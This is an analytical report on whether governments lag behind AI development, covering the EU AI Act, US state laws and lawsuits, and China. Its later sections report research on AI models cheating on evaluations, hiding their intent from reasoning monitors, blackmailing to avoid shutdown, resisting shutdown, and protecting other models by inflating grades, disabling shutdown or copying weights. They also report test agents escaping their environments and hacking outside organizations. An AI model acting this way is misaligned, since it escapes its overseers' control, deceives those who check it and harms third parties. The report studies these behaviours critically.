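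The calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the pace of AI. At a doubling time of four months, lawmakers would have to finish in about 23 months, rather than the EU's 40, to face the same 50-fold growth. A law that describes in detail what AI can do is therefore likely to be out of date when it takes effect.

But a thousandfold longer horizon doesn't mean a thousand times the danger, and many rules don't depend on the horizon at all. A duty to report serious accidents makes as much sense for an agent that works for ten minutes as for one that works for ten days. Lawmakers can also change a bill while they debate it. The 2021 draft had no rules specifically for general-purpose models, but ChatGPT appeared about halfway through the process, and the final Act covers such models. However, the 40 months exclude the time officials spent learning about the technology before the proposal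 and the time authorities needed after August 2024 to prepare for enforcement.

### Is law in a race with technology?

Several legal scholars object to the whole picture of law running after technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found it in writing about railroads, in vitro fertilization, computers and the internet, with law always losing. She objected that it treats law and technology as things whose progress one could measure on the same track. In her account, a new technology causes legal trouble when it lets people do something they couldn't do before, and often it doesn't. The electric can opener required no legislation. Where trouble does arise, she sorts it into four problems, and AI has plausible examples of each:

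- Lawmakers may need a special law to restrict or encourage the technology. Bengio's demand for proof of safety before release belongs here.
- People may be unsure how an existing law applies, for instance when an agent does damage that nobody ordered.
- A law may cover too much or too little, as a threshold for training power does once developers find another route to the same ability.
- A law may rest on an assumption that no longer holds. Safeguards that rely on the scarcity of expertise in dangerous biology could become an example if AI gives novices enough help.

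Scholars of science and technology studies, the field that examines how science and society affect each other, often see no real division between technology and society, Ryan Calo explained in Tech Policy Press' *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*. Sheila Jasanoff, a leading figure in the field, proposes that scientists and the public negotiate technical policy, with neither having the last word, according to Andrew Askland's introduction to Marchant's book. If technology and society are not separate, governments take part in technology's development from the beginning. The United States government, for example, was involved before the internet existed, because it paid in the 1960s for the research on computer networks that led to it. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, calls law a social technology for regulating how people behave as their tools change,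 and argues that it can keep up and is often far ahead.

This criticism weakens the headline more than Bengio's argument. Bennett Moses herself thought the metaphor contained "an important insight", because many legal problems do follow technical change. She also doubted that better drafting could solve them. Laws meant to be technology-neutral may treat current technologies fairly but fail with later ones, so agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting them. That work requires people who understand the technology, and the Panel found them in short supply even in rich countries. It also reported that 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Bengio's premise is easier to defend as a claim about these institutions than about law in general.

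### The laws already on the books

Governments may need few new rules. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, argues that the best tools for governing new technology already exist in the common law, the general rules that courts have developed case by case. It covers technologies from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT. Each time, in the article's account, people felt wonder and then fear, and legislators responded with special rules that were brittle, protected established companies and discouraged experiments.

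Bengio and colleagues accept that AI companies are already subject to tort, criminal and contract law. These existing laws may be enough to deal with fraud that uses an AI-written letter.

General laws work less well when harm is delayed, spread thinly over many people or hard to trace, because a court needs a victim who can show what happened and who caused it. Askland distinguishes legislation, which guides people beforehand, from courts, which settle disputes afterwards. For most products, relying on courts afterwards is tolerable, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. It has much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since it could not pay in full. Damages would also be little use to the victims of a catastrophe. The case for relying on general law is therefore weakest for the dangers that worry Bengio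 most.

### Slow, or unwilling?

Governments can move fast when they want to. On 4 November 1811, an armed gang broke into a master weaver's home in the English village of Bulwell and smashed six machines. By the following March, Parliament had sided with the factory owners and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The authorities sent in the army and hanged at least 24 of the machine-breakers, who called themselves Luddites. Peter French tells this story in his foreword to the book by Marchant and colleagues, although the book is about the slowness of law.

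If today's governments are also choosing, then "outpaced" is the wrong word for them. The United States chose to vote against the members of the UN Panel in February, and a faster procedure would not have changed that vote. Bengio's own account is consistent with this. In Geneva, according to CEOInterviews' transcript, he said that "interests at play" shape collective decisions in governments and elsewhere, but he named no companies in that answer and did not estimate how much of the delay such interests cause. He evidently thinks that policymakers could act, since he had told Transformer in February that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that this put "the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

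Slow procedure and self-interest are hard to separate as causes of delay. A company that opposes a new rule gains from every extra stage in the procedure, because it needs to win at only one of them. Collingridge's account of entrenchment connects this to the pace of AI, since more money and jobs depend on the technology each year that governments wait. Competing countries also have a reason to delay when each fears that safety rules would hold back its own industry. But lobbying doesn't always delay legislation. Established companies may welcome rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow, which is one of the complaints in *Law Proofing the Future*. Evidence that an industry has an interest in the outcome doesn't prove that it caused the delay.

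Faster procedures and more technical staff would help a government that wants to act but can't. A government that prefers not to act would do so only under pressure from voters or after a disaster. Bengio's advice to "wake up" seems aimed at this second kind.

### The case for being late

In a 2018 essay, Thierer, then a scholar at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, accepts that law trails technology and mostly welcomes this. He objects to the precautionary principle, which bars an innovation until its developers prove it harmless. He argues that people who want early control seldom say in detail what they would control or how. Societies have adapted to disruptive technologies before, and he expects them to "muddle through" again, with help from soft law such as voluntary codes and guidelines. In a later book published by the Mercatus Center, he adds that new tools have repeatedly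 raised human well-being.

The literature on the pacing problem supports Bengio's claim more than its authors may have intended. Congress locked in a mistake with its ozone rules, and repealing a law is harder than it sounds. Askland describes the work of Guido Calabresi, who worried in 1982 that legislatures leave outdated statutes in force for years and proposed letting judges revise them. Bengio and colleagues concede that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

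The disagreement comes down to a comparison. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, L the extra harm from waiting and C the cost of a rule that turns out to be mistaken. If the rule would work, acting early is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Thierer expects C to be high, because bad rules last, and L to be modest, because people adapt. Bengio expects L to be enormous for some dangers, because a catastrophe could leave people no chance to adapt. Past successes in adapting can't settle this disagreement, because they involve only technologies whose mistakes people survived. The mere possibility of a catastrophe also doesn't justify every precaution, because nobody knows p and some precautions would cost a great deal.

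C also varies from one measure to another. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy (2025)* cites seventeen researchers who want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. It replies that insisting too much on evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. Both positions can be right if the first rules, such as a duty to disclose test results, are easy to reverse and produce information. Such a rule would impose little burden if the danger proved imaginary, and it would improve everyone's estimate of p.

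Governments could also write conditional rules that impose stricter duties only when particular warning signs appear. The 2025 safety report suggested that such rules might ease the evidence dilemma, because lawmakers can agree on the response before they know whether they will need it. They would avoid another 40 months of negotiation after the warning came. But somebody would still have to notice the sign in time, and if a company used a model only internally, its own staff would be the first to see it.

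## What governments can and cannot do about AI today

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had attacked three outside organizations during tests. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves. These are the kind of warning signs that conditional rules would respond to. Officials' options depended on the powers they already had, which differ widely between the European Union, the United States and China.

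### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As written, the Act covers the dangers Bengio talks about most.

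These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawmakers wrote this one-year enforcement lag (t₃ − t₂ in the earlier notation) into the Act. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent experts. But when enforcement began, the Commission wrote that this panel had "recently held its first meeting", so it was probably active for little of that year.

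Officials have strong powers under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). When evaluating a model, they can demand its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off logging of what they do, which should make it harder for the company to prepare its model for their questions. If they find an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, they can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

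Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

Compulsory access mainly helps governments learn about AI models sooner. Before August, officials could only ask for access. The EU sought access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, for months before the company agreed in June to share it, The Next Web reported. A developer that received the same request today would face a deadline and a possible fine.

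By early September, the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) called this the first reported use of the new powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had judged the documents insufficient. Among other things, it asked whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

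On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The UN Panel estimates that AI agents' time horizon doubles in roughly that time.

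### Rules the EU has postponed

While the Commission gained powers over general-purpose models, the EU delayed another large part of the Act through a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The delayed part covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
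| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

From the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to December 2027 is 80 months, twice the 40 months it took to pass the Act.

Part of the reason is that companies needed technical standards spelling out how to comply, and these were late. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, published one standard that October, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code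 does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

In this case, the lag is in the rules, and it arose after the legislature had finished its work. Marchant's remedies for slow law, such as sunset clauses and compulsory reviews, would not have produced the missing standards. The delay also failed to satisfy the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time.

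### Does the AI Act reach inside the laboratory?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's break-ins. Under Article 2(8), which Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, quotes, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company releases a model or puts it into service. *Recital 97*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have a serious argument that the Act doesn't cover them.

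The Commission has an argument too. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memo by Pistillo (2025) for Apollo Research, points out that providers of the riskiest models have to assess and reduce risks along the model's entire life cycle, including development before release. A developer that fails to contain a model under test may have breached that duty, at least if it later sells the model in Europe. Bloomberg's sources made a similar point, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2(8) also denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, but its drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the open internet.

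The Act is harder to apply when a company never releases a model, for example when it keeps its best model in-house to write the code for the next one. Pistillo argues that the Act generally covers internal use, except for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but he accepts that the question is open. One provision he relies on concerns a system's first use "for own use in the Union", but the leading American developers do most of their research in the United States. For general-purpose models, as opposed to the systems that companies build from them, the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

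If the narrow reading of the Act prevails, the EU's rules lag behind AI development inside the companies, which is where METR found progress speeding up. To close that lag, lawmakers would have to amend the Act or a court would have to read it broadly, since more inspectors would not close it.

### Forty safety staff and a tariff threat

The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, citing a reply from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to a member of the European Parliament. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to answer essentially one question. By that measure, the safety unit could examine a few developers closely but could not check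 every important release in depth.

The European Commission can call on outside experts. The Act's expert panel has 60 members, including Bengio, who therefore advises on enforcement as well as criticizing governments. The Commission convened the panel on 9 October to discuss self-improving AI and incidents in which developers lost control of models.

The threat of US retaliation also constrains enforcement of the AI Act. In July, the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different law, and President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act, too, as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission proceeds slowly against OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it lacks staff,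 doubts its legal case or fears a trade war.

### American states and the fight to override them

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, although members of Congress have proposed several. Some states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It expressly includes risks from models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act does not. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

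Opponents of these laws have tried to stop them through pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides state law. They mainly argue that a model released in one state is available in all the others, so the strictest state would set policy for the country. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general in writing to Congress against the plan, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left it out of the bill.

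Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state laws. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order did not deter the states much. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were "increasingly" regulating AI six months later.

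The dispute over state AI laws returned to Congress in June 2026, when Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override would have applied to laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), the area SB 53 regulates. By December, the three main proposals in Congress, including Trahan's revised bill, all left stronger state laws in place (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

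Bengio's "interests at play" fit the American record better than the pacing problem does, and slow procedure explains little of it. The federal government has no rule on frontier AI partly because some of its members spent 18 months trying to remove the rules that states had made.

### Old laws, new defendants

American officials have acted faster under laws that predate AI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company announced the Hugging Face incident. The state relied on public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).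 The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Anthropic's similar disclosures partly support his first point, though a problem isn't lawful just because it is widespread.

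The suit avoids one objection to relying on general law, that a court needs a victim who can trace the harm. A public nuisance interferes with rights a community shares, so the state does not have to find an individual who lost money. But courts may reject this theory. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a public nuisance claim against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson and threw out a $465 million verdict because it thought the state was stretching the doctrine too far.

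California has also learned things the public did not know. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, the complaint alleges, but it had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. If the numbers are correct, a few weeks of ordinary legal pressure revealed more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. That would be good evidence that governments can shorten the lag in knowledge without new AI laws, at least after something has gone visibly wrong.

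California's request for court orders matters more than its request for money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a tiny sum for a frontier company. Courts can count violations in other ways that produce far larger sums, and California also wants any profits from the alleged practices.

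Others have used similar laws. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the suit as the first of its kind by a state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

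Public Citizen, a consumer group, and other nonprofits went furthest by asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models. On 12 November they filed suit in San Francisco against five companies under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). They cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit seems unlikely to succeed, because a judge would have to settle a question of national policy under a consumer statute.

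The November midterm elections may matter more than any of these cases. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that any bill still has to get past a president who prefers light regulation. He sees that as a chance for a modest law that both sides could accept. Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each house required to override a veto. Without a compromise, federal rules could keep lagging behind AI until a new president takes office in January 2029.

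### China's early start

China regulated chatbots sooner than the EU or the United States. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, a separate rule has required labels on AI-generated content. China's record is some evidence against the claim that governments in general cannot keep up with AI.

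China moved quickly partly because the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies could issue the Measures themselves, without the years of bargaining between a parliament and member states that the EU needed. Their requirements were also simpler. The assessments focus on what a chatbot tells people, especially politically forbidden content, which officials had long experience policing. That experience is of little use for assessing whether an agent might escape its developer's control.

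The Measures, China's main rules for generative AI, also have a gap much like Europe's. They do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If AI agents being tested in a Shanghai laboratory broke into another company's servers, China's cybersecurity and criminal laws would apply, but the Measures would not.

China may be moving towards a broader AI law. Its economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). Those standards could cover models before release if officials apply them at that stage. There is some reason to doubt that a law will follow, because the State Council, China's cabinet, promised a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024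 and then dropped it from the 2025 plan. On frontier risks, China therefore lags in its rules. It is hard to judge from outside how strictly officials would enforce a new law against companies that the country counts on to compete with America.

### Governments with no frontier developer to regulate

Most countries have no domestic frontier developer to sue. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that in 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The EU can still make foreign companies comply because they want its customers. A small country that made the same demands might lose access to their models.

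The Panel's figure of 118 countries outside the major governance discussions comes from UN Trade and Development, which also found that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. But a country could join those discussions and have a strategy without being able to inspect a model. The shortage of technical staff is better evidence of what governments can do, since most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

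Governments can't rely entirely on the work of better-equipped regulators. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages. An evaluation in Brussels could easily miss such a scam. The Panel suggests creating regional safety institutes and lending technical staff to regulators, which would be cheaper than every government building its own laboratory.

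Governments in these countries lag first because they lack knowledge of AI, and a new law would do little until someone knew enough to apply it. The Panel also found that the dozens of governance instruments in use around the world rarely include ways to measure whether they work. The number of rules a country has adopted is therefore a poor guide to how well it governs AI.

### Is the gap closing?

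In September, Bengio told The Guardian that he was "more optimistic than many observers because I see the public moving", according to The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). He recalled how fast governments acted once they understood the danger of the pandemic. Three weeks later, he wrote in his open letter that sufficient regulation was not on track to arrive in time. Both statements can be true, since governments can speed up and still be late. The pandemic comparison depends on voters being able to see the danger, but much of what worries Bengio would happen inside companies.

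There is evidence that governments are gaining ground. When Bengio spoke in Geneva in July, the European Commission had no power under the AI Act to force a developer to hand over anything, but now it does. California sued less than four months after the first public report of an incident. At the pace the UN Panel reported, AI agents' time horizon would not quite double in that time. Officials who already have a usable law can respond about as fast as the technology advances.

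Once a suit is filed, however, the courts could take years to order any change at OpenAI, and its models would probably be far more capable by then. The EU had opened no formal investigation by 6 December, and it has postponed its high-risk rules. Congress has passed nothing on frontier AI. Officials acted on the break-ins only after the companies had disclosed them, and the gap between 80 incidents and 27 suggests that disclosure can leave out a lot.

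On balance, the record since July supports Bengio on new rules and on what officials know, but it counts against GZERO's headline as a general statement. Governments can question and sue developers soon after a visible failure, but they have not shown that they can find a dangerous system before it fails, which Bengio's demand for proof of safety would require. The best tool any government has for this is the Commission's right to inspect a model with an employee's level of access, but the Commission had not announced any such inspection by early December.

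## Reliability: whether AI systems do what they are asked

Bengio also argues that developers cannot make an AI system pursue the goals they choose, and that testing cannot show whether it does. The three examples he gave in Geneva, which were cheating by GPT-5.6, blackmail to avoid shutdown and the protection of other AIs, are all based on published research. That research is good evidence that AI systems are unreliable, but much weaker evidence that they have anything like a will to survive.

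### How training can teach cheating

Training adjusts a language model's billions of weights a little at a time to improve the model's score. When the model has a fault, a programmer can't look for the lines of code that cause it, as they could in an ordinary program.

In reinforcement learning, the score stands in for what the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants working code and rewards any code that passes a set of tests. Let q be the chance that an honest attempt passes, r the chance that a cheating attempt passes, and c the share of attempts in which the model cheats. The average reward is then

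R = (1 − c) × q + c × r

Training rewards a model when its work passes grading, so it favors cheating whenever cheating passes more often than honest work. On hard tasks, honest work seldom passes, so even a cheat that rarely works can earn more reward. The developer can penalize the cheats that graders catch, but training still rewards the ones they miss.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained agents against a monitor that read their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating, but their reasoning no longer revealed their intent.

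A model that learns to cheat can also start misbehaving in other ways. Anthropic gave an experimental model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began sabotaging safety tools and cooperating with malicious actors, which nobody had trained it to do, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Because the researchers supplied the hints, the result is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

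A developer can't reliably infer a model's goal from its behavior in training. A model that aims to write good code and a model that aims to pass tests behave identically wherever the tests are sound. The goal is also hard to determine from the model's weights. When Claude 4 models blackmailed people in experiments, Anthropic, their developer, did not know why, according to its *Teaching Claude why*. The company's later training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, or the behavior might have come from the initial training on text and persisted through the later training. Anthropic had to run experiments on a smaller model before it concluded that the second explanation was largely right. The company's alignment training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools.

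### The evaluation of GPT-5.6

Bengio was almost certainly referring to the evaluation that METR (2026) published on 26 June, less than three weeks before GZERO released his interview, though he did not name it. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model, its usual software tasks. METR counted it as cheating if the model tried to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

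The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to estimate, because the answer depended on how METR counted it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

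METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the standard method put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, although other evidence led METR to think the model was close to the state of the art.

Bengio's summary, that no earlier AI had cheated as much, is a little too broad. METR compared public models in a single setup and could count only the cheating it detected, so a model that cheated more skillfully might have appeared to cheat less. METR also warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

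He also left out a hopeful part of METR's conclusion, that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR inferred this because the misbehavior was fairly overt and OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

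OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment training, and it may well be right. But infrequent cheating can also be suspicious, so a lower rate alone isn't reassuring. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether the model has really improved, which evaluators don't normally get before a release.

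### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

The blackmail finding comes from experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025. Researchers gave Claude access to fictional company emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers also used blackmail.

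A separate experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad also describes, tested whether models would let a computer shut them down. The researchers asked 13 models to solve a series of math problems and told each one partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

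Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, offered a less dramatic explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. They work at Google DeepMind and ran a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and in 84% when they added a warning that it should allow a shutdown. When they made clear that shutdown mattered more than the math and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model, which should have led it to resist if it had a strong drive to survive.

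They concluded that the model had been trying to finish its assignment and could not tell which of two conflicting instructions took priority. They called this accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and distinguished it from the risk of a model pursuing its own agenda.

Critics commenting on the article thought the DeepMind reading missed the point. They argued that staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its math is already following the reasoning that worries them. Users can forbid individual behaviors of this kind but can't list them all in advance. A defender of the DeepMind reading replied that a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much less dangerous than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can tell the first model what its limits are.

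The critics have the better case on reliability, since few users would think to tell a model that shutdown takes priority over everything else. But the experiment is poor evidence that models want to survive. Unclear instructions don't explain the blackmail study as well. According to a passage one commenter quoted, most models still blackmailed when Anthropic assigned them no goal and told them their replacement had the same aims. Anthropic could not say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion of the setup.

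Anthropic has also made progress since then, which counts against the strongest version of Bengio's premise. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in this test. In the company's experiments on an older model, training on good behavior in situations similar to the tests lowered the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the model's values and ethics to each example lowered it to 3%. Examples in which the model advised a person with an ethical dilemma worked equally well, though they were very different from the tests. Developers can evidently influence how their models behave in new situations, even if they can't guarantee it.

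### Models that protect other models

Bengio's remark about "natural collusion" refers to research from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) set up a fictional company where one model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Company files or the tested model's own stored notes described how well the two had worked together, but nobody asked the tested model to protect the other one.

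All eight models acted to protect another AI model to some extent, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown unethical, so a supervisor would have noticed that it had not done what it was asked.

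*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed that the behavior exists and is stronger towards trusted colleagues, but did not confirm the size of the effect. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different figures when they reran that model, which Google may have changed in the meantime.

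The replication also replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models tested this way did not differ significantly in how much they protected humans and AIs, so "collusion" is probably the wrong word. A model that protects both may have learned too broad a rule against causing harm, one of the explanations Potter's team considered. A company that uses one AI to supervise another still can't trust the grades, but it has little reason to suspect that the AIs favor each other over people.

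### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and Vaid's study from November suggests that a team can behave much worse than its members do alone. He gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. He told them not to tailor their code to the tests. Agents could stay honest by pointing out the bad test, or by handing in a sound solution and accepting that it would not pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

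When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

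An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid thinks agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and his experiments with different labels support this. But the next agent can also learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which may be why agents cheated despite the rejections.

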